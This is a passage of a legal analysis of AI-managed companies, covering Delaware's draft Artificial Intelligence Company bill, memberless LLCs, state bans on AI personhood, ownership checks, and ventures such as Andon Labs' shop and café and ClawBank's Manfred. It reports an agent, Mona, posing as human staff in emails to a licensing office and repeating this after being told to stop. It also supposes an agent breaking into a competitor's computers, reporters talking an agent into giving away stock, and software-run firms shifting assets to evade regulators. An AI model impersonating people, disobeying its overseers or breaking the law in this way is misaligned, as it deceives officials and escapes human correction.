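Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts if they disliked memberless companies. LoPucki thinks they won't, because states and small countries earn fees from forming companies. If a legislature insisted on human control, founders who wanted a company without humans would form it elsewhere, and the state or country would lose some of that income. Legislators in Delaware and Argentina are already considering proposals for AI-managed companies.

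An existing company can also leave a state that tightens its rules by forming a new company elsewhere, transferring its assets to it and dissolving. The printer and the servers don't have to move. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre describe an extreme version, as reported by Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. In their scenario, thousands of companies run by software register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group goes to court, shifts the assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

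Regulators would also struggle to find these companies, because most US states do not record who controls the companies they charter. LoPucki relies here on experiments by the political scientist J.C. Sharman. In the largest, Sharman's team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent required no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada corporation without putting his name on the incorporation documents. The corporation then opened an account at one of the five largest US banks, using a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

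Those experiments are more than ten years old, but American law has changed less than one might expect. In 2018 a bill to make companies disclose their beneficial owners was stuck in Congress, and LoPucki cited an estimate that its predecessor had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress enacted such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States, the ones that most worried LoPucki.

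LoPucki's account of competition for fees is harder to reconcile with his own survey of eight foreign jurisdictions. Competition had not removed every rule, even in the three that sell companies mainly to foreigners: the Cayman Islands, Switzerland and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight required a company to have an owner when it was formed, and only the Cayman Islands and the free-trade zone required no human at all. But he did find several permissive jurisdictions, any one of which would be enough for a founder.

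Blaszczyk replies that there is no race to deregulate DAOs, because the ordinary LLC had already removed the constraints. The DAO statutes add paperwork and grounds for dissolution, lawyers have advised clients to avoid them, and several prominent projects registered as ordinary Delaware LLCs. He acknowledges that nobody has measured this systematically. If he is right, LoPucki was wrong to expect states to compete for these organizations by relaxing their rules. But his argument also implies that repealing every DAO statute would do little to keep a human in control, because the ordinary LLC, the most permissive option, would remain.

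### How far one state's permission extends

If Wyoming accepts Ruth's memberless company, the internal affairs doctrine would ordinarily let it sell maps in Minnesota, even if Minnesota would not have allowed her to form it. Wyoming law would also determine what the company has to disclose about its owners. Only Wyoming, as the state of formation, could dissolve it. LoPucki objects to the doctrine's name because these "internal" rules also affect creditors, accident victims and the police. In many European countries, the law of the place of formation even determines whether a court can pierce the veil.

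The doctrine does not cover what the company does to other people. If its driver hits a cyclist in Minneapolis, Minnesota law decides whether the driver was careless and what the company owes. Minnesota can also prosecute crimes committed there and require a license for businesses such as lending or insurance. California's rule against blaming harm on an AI's autonomy, in force since January 2026, is also a liability rule, so a company can't avoid it by forming in Wyoming.

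Minnesota can also seize whatever the company keeps in the state. This is a serious threat to a company that owns a warehouse there, but it matters very little to one that sells downloads from rented servers and holds its money in cryptocurrency.

States already make companies formed elsewhere register, name a local agent and pay fees before doing business. They may also impose stricter conditions, though they rarely do, as long as these do not interfere with interstate commerce. Minnesota could perhaps refuse to register any company that has no human in control. Such a rule would invite a constitutional challenge, since Delaware's highest court has held that the Constitution requires states to respect the internal affairs doctrine. LoPucki thinks the US Supreme Court has come close to holding the same, but it has not done so. Hoel and Aguirre, who want every company operating in a jurisdiction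 to have a responsible human, concede that they have not worked out how far a jurisdiction could restrict companies formed elsewhere.

A few places already apply some of their own company law to companies formed elsewhere. California does so for certain corporations based mainly in the state, and Germany traditionally required companies headquartered there to incorporate under German law. The European Court of Justice weakened rules like Germany's in 1999, when it held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark. LoPucki thinks California's rules would barely affect a company run by software, because they mostly concern relations between shareholders and directors, who in such a company would be nominees or absent.

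### Do the bans on AI personhood apply?

The state laws that deny legal personhood to AI were not written to stop AI agents from operating through companies. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the sponsor of Idaho's ban, the first of its kind, warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute, reproduced in *Prohibition of AI Personhood*, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", but it does not revoke the status of any company that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022.

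Companies newer than that date don't need the exemption, because an LLC is not an AI even if an AI makes all its decisions. To apply the ban to a memberless company, a judge would have to find that recognizing the company amounts to granting personhood to its software. The argument is not absurd. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, believes that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal status of corporations operated through AI, and wants the state to repeal it. But courts normally treat a company as separate from whoever controls it, and the statute doesn't require them to do otherwise.

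Utah bans recognizing AI as a legal person as well as making it one, which gives an opponent a slightly stronger argument against a company from another state in a Utah court. The Utah Code's list of things denied personhood includes AI, land, weather and plants but not companies, although the bill's sponsor said that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it". North Dakota's bill originally denied personhood to corporations, but Liebman notes that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person".

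When Tennessee's sponsors announced their bill, they complained that businesses had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Yet the bill as introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, kept companies within the definition of "person". Tennessee's DAO statute also lets a smart contract manage an LLC, so the state can deny that a program is a person and still let it manage a company, which is legally a person.

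Hoel and Aguirre also conclude that the bans in general do not cover a company run by software. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that many of the bills share nearly identical text, so the gap is likely to recur. Even Ohio's pending bill against appointing AI managers would not cover Bayern's design, because that design does not appoint the software to any position.

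## Draft laws for companies managed by AI

While other states were denying personhood to AI, Delaware officials were drafting a bill that would let AI agents manage companies. Delaware's decision matters well beyond its borders because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

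Delaware News announced a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026 for a regulatory sandbox, a program in which selected firms test something new under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. The *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a group working out the sandbox's structure and preparing to turn it into a draft bill. The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026, and would create a new type of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

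Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would need both a manager and a member, and the manager would have to be software.

### The manager, the member and the representative

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention" to reach predetermined goals. The member designates one as manager. Company law usually requires a manager to be a "person", so the draft counts an AI agent as a person, but only when the word refers to the manager. The manager is also the AIC's agent in the legal sense, a status that the Restatement of Agency denies to programs. So if the software orders paper, the AIC has bought it, and the company doesn't need Bayern's clause tying its actions to a program's output. The software itself still can't own property or sue.

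An AIC has exactly one member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. The member's name goes on the public certificate of formation, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC can keep its owners' names off the record. An individual who dies or goes bankrupt stops being the member at once, as does an entity that dissolves. An AIC with no member dissolves without a 90-day grace period. The operating agreement cannot change this rule, so the clause that Bayern's memberless LLC depends on would have no effect.

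The member may change the agent's training and abilities and, by default, can dissolve the AIC at any time. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and name a new agent within 30 days. A founder might weaken some of these provisions through the operating agreement, because the draft's list of terms that the agreement may not contain protects automatic dissolution but not the member's right to dissolve the company. Bayern based his argument about the uniform act on the same kind of omission.

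Every AIC also needs a member representative, a human whom the member chooses to act for it. The AIC's registered agent must have this person's name and contact details and must forward lawsuits to them. By accepting the post, the representative consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC's business. The draft sets no qualifications for the job and does not require the representative to be able to switch the software off.

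An ordinary Delaware LLC can be its own registered agent, but an AIC must use one that serves more than 50 entities that are not AICs and keeps a staffed office in the state. This would prevent an AI agent that controlled several AICs from having them accept each other's legal papers.

### What the software knew and intended

Fraud and many other claims require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, but it is hard to say what knowledge and intent mean when a program makes the decisions. The draft law would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

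Suppose an AIC sells a hiker's map showing a footbridge that a flood destroyed, and the agent's training data included a news report of the flood. The AIC could not easily defend itself by saying that no human at the company had read the report. Read literally, the rule is very broad, because a language model trained on much of the public web can derive an enormous number of facts. Courts would have to work out the limits of the presumption, since the draft does not specify what evidence would rebut it.

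The presumption of knowledge covers the agent and the AIC but not the member. It would help an injured person win a case against the company, but it would not help prove that the member knew what the software was doing, as some claims against the member require.

### Trading inside the sandbox

Ruth could not apply to the sandbox herself. The draft's chapter on AICs allows an individual to be the member, but its chapter on the sandbox allows only entities organized under Delaware law to apply. Ruth's Maps LLC would have to apply and then become the sole member of a new company. The new company's name must show what kind of company it is, so it might be called Atlas AIC. During the trial, every AIC would be owned by another entity, and any human owner would own it only indirectly, through at least one entity.

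A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court, would normally decide on each application within 30 days. Nobody could appeal its decision. The applicant would have to show that both the applicant and the proposed AIC have enough capital, and swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI agent. The committee could exempt the applicant from particular regulations and licensing requirements, unless the agency in charge of a rule objected, but criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

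Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, when the test will end and where to complain. It must also disclose that the member has a liability shield and that Delaware does not endorse the product. A customer who goes ahead after receiving this notice accepts the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, as the only forum for disputes about the transaction. The notice cannot help someone like the cyclist, who would learn of the shield only after the accident.

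The draft's definitions could shrink the program by excluding individual customers. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and "entity" excludes individuals. As written, Atlas AIC could sell maps to an incorporated bookstore but not to a hiker. The drafters may not have intended this, because the required notice must include where counterparties can take consumer protection complaints. If they did intend it, the trial would be much safer for the public than the debate about it suggests, but it would also provide little evidence about how AI-run companies treat ordinary customers.

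The secretary of state could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was, or soon would be, breaking the law, going beyond the approved test or harming the interests of Delaware residents. The participant could appeal to the committee but no further. Creditors, the attorney general and the secretary of state could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acting unlawfully or operating outside its stated purpose. Creditors of a memberless LLC in Minnesota have no such power.

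The public would see much less than the state would. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and a complaint against a participant or the findings of an investigation would not become public just because officials shared them with another agency. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. If an agent behaved badly in the first year, other states considering similar laws might not hear about it until the program ended, unless prosecutors brought a case.

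Each test could last at most 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after the state started it, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. People could still sue after these periods end. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice that gives people with unknown claims three years to sue, but its member has to keep the records for only two years after leaving the sandbox. Someone who sued in the third year might find that the member had lawfully destroyed the records of the agent's decisions.

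### When the member has to pay

Section 81-303 gives owners ordinary limited liability. It also blocks two arguments for holding them liable anyway, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act in question. Plaintiffs often argue that a company was a mere instrument of its owner, which is one of the usual grounds for veil piercing. They may also argue that the company was the owner's agent, since people generally answer for those who act on their behalf and under their control.

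This matters more for an AIC than for most companies, because a member that chooses the software, trains it and can retrain it at will has the kind of control that makes both arguments plausible. Without the second layer, a court might well decide that Atlas AIC was simply Ruth's Maps LLC acting through a program.

The shield has two exceptions, which apply however much capital the AIC has. First, the member is liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. A violation counts as "willful" even if the person only should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Second, the member is liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose stated in the certificate. The manager must document every action in a signed record that the member can read, so if a map company began lending money,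 a member who never looked at the record would have trouble claiming ignorance.

Neither exception clearly covers a misaligned agent that breaks the law during normal business. For example, Atlas AIC's agent might break into a competitor's computers to copy its maps, without anyone at Ruth's Maps LLC wanting this or knowing of it. On a natural reading, the member would not have used the AIC to break the law, and selling maps is the AIC's stated purpose. A court might hold that an AIC can have only lawful purposes, so any crime falls outside them, but the competitor would still have to show that the member should have noticed. A plaintiff could also sue the member for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the software, because the draft leaves in place other law that makes people liable for their own conduct.

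### How much capital is enough

An AIC must meet five conditions to be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its kind of business and pay its debts as they come due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents, such as short-term securities that it can sell at once. The secretary of state sets the minimum, and the draft does not give a figure.

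Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and Atlas AIC has $300,000 in cash, $900,000 in total assets (including the cash) and $500,000 in liabilities. Its total assets must exceed $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000, and they do so by $150,000. Its cash exceeds the minimum by $50,000. If it also satisfies the three general requirements, it is adequately capitalized.

An AIC may not pay its member so much that the company would fail the test afterward. Atlas AIC can pay out at most $50,000 in cash, because a larger payment would take its cash below $250,000. The asset test alone would allow almost $150,000. Since the draft counts any transfer of property as a distribution, the member could take some of the difference in equipment or map rights.

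Now suppose the AIC has paid nothing out but learns of a possible claim for $200,000. If the claim counts in full, the total that its assets must exceed rises to $950,000, and the AIC fails the test.

| Atlas AIC's position | Cash | Total assets | Liabilities plus minimum capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 | Passes |
| After paying out $50,000 in cash | $250,000 | $850,000 | $750,000 | Passes, with no cash to spare |
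| No payout, but a $200,000 claim pending | $300,000 | $900,000 | $950,000 | Fails |

The result in the last row depends on how the AIC values the claim. The draft includes contingent liabilities but doesn't specify whether to count them in full or multiply them by the probability of having to pay. If the AIC may discount the $200,000 claim this way, it passes whenever that probability is below 75 percent. A member who wants to keep the shield therefore has a reason to underestimate the probability.

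Timing also favors the member. The shield depends on the AIC's finances when the harmful act occurred, so liability for the harm itself does not count. If Atlas AIC was in the position shown in the first row when its driver hit the cyclist, a $2 million claim would not remove the shield. The cyclist's best reply would be that a delivery business with $300,000 in cash and no insurance never had "sufficient capital" for its work. The draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but does not require it.

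Another clause may remove much of the member's protection from liability. The member must keep adding capital as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty themselves. In the last row of the table, the member would owe a little over $50,000. After a $2 million accident, it would owe more than $1.85 million, without anyone having to prove that it did something wrong. On this reading, the member hardly has limited liability. Yet section 81-303 also protects the member from having to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because of its status as a member. The legislature could settle this conflict before it passes the bill; otherwise, a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

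The answer may not matter much if the member has no money. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the continuing duty covers the AIC's capital, not the member's. Ruth's Maps LLC could show that it has enough capital in January and pay its savings to Ruth in June. Laws against hiding assets from creditors might apply to that payment, but the cyclist would have to sue again to find out.

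### A member with no human behind it

The draft requires an AIC to have at least one member. That member can be an LLC, and the draft does not require the LLC to have a human owner. This leaves open whether the LLC could itself have no member.

A Delaware LLC that had lost its own members would be a weak candidate for the AIC's member, because it would normally have to find a new member in time or dissolve, and the AIC would then dissolve too. A memberless Wyoming LLC could not be the AIC's member directly, because only Delaware entities qualify.

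But a Wyoming LLC can own a Delaware LLC. Ruth could form a company in Wyoming, have it own Ruth's Maps LLC, make Ruth's Maps LLC the member of Atlas AIC, and then withdraw from the Wyoming company. If Bayern is right about Wyoming law, every company below it would have a member, but none would have a human owner. Two Delaware LLCs that owned each other would also work, without relying on a memberless company. Ruth could leave after the committee had approved the application. The draft requires a public filing when an AIC gets a new member, but not when that member gets a new owner.

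The committee could stop this if it was paying attention. It can demand any information from applicants, add its own conditions and require regular reports, so it could make applicants name the humans behind each member and report any changes. That may be good enough for a small trial in which officials read every application, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent law under which anyone could form an AIC by filing a certificate.

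Nothing in the draft makes the human representative liable for the AIC's debts or for the missing capital. Representatives sign filings under penalty of perjury, and those who sign one they know to be false can owe damages to people who relied on it. They also remain liable under general law for wrongs they commit themselves. A court could question an honest representative of an ownerless chain under oath, which would be of some use, but could not collect the cyclist's award from them. Because honest representatives would face very little risk of liability to the AIC's victims, the job would suit the nominees whom LoPucki describes.

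### The argument over the bill

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue publicly for the bill. John Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, whose office would run the sandbox. Their article, published in Fortune (2026), repeats the argument from Nay's 2023 essay with Gervais that a legal form creates a defined target, and adds that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct visible and traceable. They also point out that the modern corporation, the series LLC and the public benefit corporation were all controversial before businesses widely adopted them. According to Spotlight Delaware, supporters also value the chance to test how autonomous AI businesses operate.

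The argument about a target is sound but incomplete. An AIC would have a name, an address for lawsuits, a known member and at least some money, which is more than Bayern's company would have. But an ordinary LLC run by software can be sued too, and the bill would still let founders use one. Founders who chose an AIC would get a stronger liability shield and exemptions from regulation in return for accepting the capital rules, the disclosures and a $1,000 annual tax. Those who don't want to be traced would have no reason to apply. As with the DAO statutes, lawyers might well advise clients to use the ordinary LLC instead.

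The shield has attracted the most criticism. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the protection looked too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped. Baker has a point about the justification, because members of an ordinary LLC already have limited liability. The bill's supporters need to explain why someone who hands a business to software should get more protection than someone who hires a human manager. Perhaps few people would take part in a trial if every mistake by the agent could be traced to them, but that would justify only a temporary shield, and the duty to add capital may discourage them anyway.

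Money may be part of the explanation. Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees that forming AICs could bring in, and TechSpot notes that corporate taxes and fees already supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. LoPucki expected this incentive to drive states toward permissive company law. But the draft is less permissive than LoPucki's theory would predict, because it requires a member and minimum capital and allows immediate suspension.

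On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the proposal. Comer wanted details of any safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee said it was concerned about potential harm and a lack of transparency. Comer may not lead the inquiry for long, because Democrats take control of the House on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and committee chairs come from the majority party.

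Quinn reported that as of November 19 the proposal was still a draft and had not been introduced in the General Assembly. It will likely be introduced in 2027. Because it imposes a tax and fees, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it, so a minority could block it or force changes to the shield.

Argentina's 2026 proposal would allow companies without human directors. These companies would still have owners, so the rules on shareholders would determine whether a human had to answer for the business. Delaware's draft could also admit foreign companies of this kind. Its sandbox committee could make agreements with foreign regulators to recognize businesses authorized elsewhere as participants, and to let AICs operate abroad in return.

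## Companies that AI agents already run, and the identity checks they meet

The owner of an ordinary company can already let an AI agent make its business decisions, without waiting for Delaware's bill. Three ventures drew attention in 2026 for doing something like this: a shop in San Francisco, an Ohio LLC that an agent reportedly formed, and a financial service that lets agents open company bank accounts. There is no evidence that any of them involves a memberless company. People or firms are responsible for the shop and the bank accounts, but the Ohio agent's developer has not made clear who owns the LLC.

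### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market sells books, candles, prints and games in the Cow Hollow district. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of opening the shop and running it profitably. Luna was given a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

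Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner", but the reporting does not support the claim of AI ownership. Co-founder Axel Backlund told ABC News that he and his partner Lukas Petersson had signed the lease (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). The shop's workers have contracts with Andon Labs, not with Luna, and the lab guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An unpaid landlord or employee would therefore know whom to sue.

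Accounts differ more about who paid for the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes it as "Anthropic-backed", but Stan says Andon Labs paid. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog written in Luna's voice, also credits the lab with providing "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". Anthropic makes the model and hosted one of the lab's earlier experiments, and Axios may have meant only that.

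How much Luna decides alone is also uncertain. Petersson told a Fortune conference in June that agents were running real businesses without human decision-makers. Two months later, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Andon Labs' records show that humans were involved at each important step. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but stopped applying it. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

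An SFGate reporter who visited in September also found that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions. According to Slashdot's summary of the visit, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), screens in the shop showed that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Legally, this is the arrangement in which Ruth keeps her company and an agent manages it, except that Andon Labs seems to supervise more closely than many owners would.

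### Vending machines and a café

Andon Labs began with vending machines. By August 2025 it had seven, with more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One was in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Another project ended in bankruptcy after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the agent into giving away its inventory. These losses were small and fell on the people running the experiments.

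The lab also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. Andon Labs employs the baristas, and Petersson says the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. Here too, the agent works inside a conventional company and needs no new legal form.

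Mona's dealings with the alcohol licensing office show a weakness in any identity check that only asks for a name. Mona emailed the office while posing as Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. After the lab told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. The officials had the name of a real person, but that person had not written to them. This happened even though Mona was not trying to hide the café's owner.

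In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it would let others use Pion, its software for handing a business to agents with access to email, phones and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. If it spreads, many business owners who use it will be less interested than Andon Labs in watching what the agent does.

### Manfred and the Ohio LLC

The case closest to Bayern's idea is also the hardest to verify. ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on May 1, 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without a direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio. ClawBank also said that Manfred had obtained an insured bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet and an employer identification number, the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives to businesses. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms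 its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes developer Justice Conder as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no agent had done this before.

Nearly everything known about Manfred comes from ClawBank. Neither JBizNews nor Griffin reports any confirmation from Ohio, the IRS or a bank. ClawBank also used the announcement to advertise to customers that agents using its service could now form registered companies themselves. It is unclear what "without direct instruction" means for an agent whose developer was building the ability to form companies.

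In a manifesto published in April, before the company was registered in Ohio, Manfred claimed to already have a bank account. A company cannot hold an account before it exists, so either the claim was false or the account belonged to someone else.

BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a blockchain infrastructure firm, states that no human signed the company's founding documents. It also explains that this is difficult to believe because the IRS application must name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the business. Either ClawBank named a human, whether Conder or someone else, and Manfred does not control the company on paper, or the form contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate. ClawBank has not said which, but it seems much more likely that the form names a human.

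BlockEden.xyz treats Aineko as a single-member LLC. If that is right, Aineko has an owner, presumably Conder or one of his companies, such as Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio, through which he built ClawBank. The same people probably supplied whatever money Manfred has. To become the kind of company Bayern describes, Aineko would need its member to withdraw and an operating agreement that ties the company to Manfred's output. No public account describes either step.

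There is also little sign of a business. Conder said in May that Manfred was built to trade cryptocurrency but that the trading feature was not yet ready. Even if every claim is true, Manfred has shown only that an agent can complete the paperwork for a company, not that it can run one that no human owns.

### Bank accounts for agents

Meow, a financial technology company, sells a more conventional version of the same idea. In April, it announced that a customer's agent could open a checking account, issue cards, send invoices and request payments (Crawford, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*). In late May, it added company formation and promised that each agent could have its own LLC, account and card (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*).

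Twelve days later, Meow described its product more modestly. *The One-Prompt Business* (Arvanaghi, 2026) says that fully automated formation of an LLC "doesn't exist yet" and lists agent-driven incorporation among Meow's plans. For now, the customer forms the company through a filing service, and the agent helps choose a state, prepares the information and watches for the tax number. This June account is more believable, since a company has little reason to understate what its product can do.

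Meow, which is not a bank, offers accounts through two insured banks, Cross River and Grasshopper. The agent can enter the company's details and confirm an email address, but a human has to do the next step. According to Arvanaghi's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (2026), the beneficial owner receives a link to an identity-checking service, enters a Social Security number, photographs a driver's license and takes a selfie. If another LLC owns the company, the applicant has to trace the ownership up to natural persons.

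Meow also requires a copy of the operating agreement, to see who may open accounts for the company. Nobody has to file that agreement with the state, which helps Bayern's design. Ruth could keep her unusual clauses out of the public record, but she would have to show them to Meow. A compliance officer would probably question a clause that requires the company to do whatever a program determines.

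The checks are weaker once the account is open. By default, Meow's agents can look at balances and prepare payments, and the customer must approve each transfer. A customer who accepts the risk can turn off the approval step and let the agent pay on its own. The identity check takes about five minutes, so an owner could complete it and then ignore the business for months. That owner would still be a member with a verified name. In the arrangement Meow describes, the customer is normally the owner, the signatory and the source of the money.

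Meow's posts are marketing and do not describe any particular company that an agent runs, so they cannot show how common such companies are. The other cases are biased in a different way, because Andon Labs and ClawBank both wanted publicity, while someone who set up a memberless company to avoid liability would not. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, writes in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that companies without humans may already exist with nobody checking. He gives no example, but he is right that one would be hard to notice, because few countries let the public see who ultimately owns a company.

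### Where a company has to name a human

Suppose Ruth wants to set up her map company in Delaware and leave an AI agent to run it. She would be asked for a human's name several times before the business was running, and US law treats these requests quite differently.

| Step | Human the rule requires | Who answers for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware certificate of formation | Nobody has to be named as owner, but someone must sign | The signer, under penalty of perjury |
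| Registered agent | A natural person as the company's contact | Mainly the company, which can lose its agent and then its certificate |
| Federal tax number | A responsible party who controls the company | The person who signs the application, under penalty of perjury |
| Bank account | Anyone who owns at least 25 percent, and one person who manages the company | The person who certifies the details, if they knowingly deceive the bank |
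| Federal beneficial ownership report | Nobody, if the company was formed in the United States | Nobody, because there is no report to file |

The state filing is the easiest step. Knobel observes that incorporation procedures in most countries, perhaps all, implicitly require a person, which can be another company. Britain's form, for instance, requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, but Delaware's certificate does not.

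If Ruth gives her own name as the registered agent's contact and then leaves, the registered agent may keep forwarding lawsuits to her even though she no longer has authority to answer them.

The tax number is a more serious obstacle for a memberless company. Ruth can truthfully name herself as the responsible party while she controls the business. After she withdraws, the IRS expects the company to report a new responsible party within 60 days, and the company has no human who qualifies. If it reported no one, the number would not stop working when the deadline passed, but the company would be breaking a federal rule from its first months without an owner.

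Under the Treasury Department's customer due diligence rule, a bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of a company, and also one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Arvanaghi treats these requirements as one, which obscures the fact that a company with no 25 percent owner must still name a manager. This applies to a company whose ownership is split among a thousand strangers and to a company with no members. If software makes every decision, the company cannot truthfully name a manager, and a bank that follows the rule should turn it away.

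Ruth could open the account before she leaves, while all her answers to the bank are still true. Banks are supposed to update their records if they learn of a change during normal monitoring, but they don't have to ask every customer every month who is in charge. Keeping an account would therefore be much easier for a memberless company than opening one. The company could also hold cryptocurrency instead of using a bank, as Bayern imagined in 2014, but it would then have trouble paying taxes, wages and most suppliers.

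To fill this gap, Congress required most small companies to file a beneficial ownership report telling the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 percent of them or exercised substantial control. Since the Treasury exempted domestic companies in 2025, the requirement covers only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, and even these need not report owners who are US persons. Anyone who willfully files a false report can be fined or imprisoned for up to two years.

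An Ohio LLC no longer has to file this report, so BlockEden.xyz is out of date in listing it among Manfred's legal problems. Because the exemption covers only domestic companies, a memberless company run by software would have to tell the Treasury who controlled it if it came from the Marshall Islands and registered in Minnesota, but not if it was formed in Wyoming. The names of the humans who control a domestic company are now held mainly by its bank and the IRS, and a person the company has injured cannot look them up with either.

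### Whether anyone asks

These rules matter only if people apply them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the field experiment that LoPucki relied on. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman ran it and reported it at length in their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and emailed firms that form companies for a fee. Under international standards, such firms should establish who their customers are.

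The researchers randomly varied the emails to compare how firms treated different customers. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions gave the customer a nationality and occupation that suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international standards or the penalties for ignoring them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

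LoPucki's figure, that almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, counts only firms that replied, and some that did not reply may have been turning away a suspicious customer. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay extra made them less careful. Firms in tax havens asked for identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which suggests that pressure on the havens had worked better than the general standards.

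The experiment is good evidence that identity checks can be very loose in practice despite written rules. It applies fairly well to AI agents in one respect, because the whole exchange took place by email between strangers, and agents are now good at email. But the researchers recorded what the firms asked for and did not buy the companies, so the results don't show whether a bank would have accepted one. The customers were all supposed to be humans hiding their ownership, so the experiment did not test how a firm would respond to a company with no owner. The results also date from before banks had to apply the 25 percent rule.

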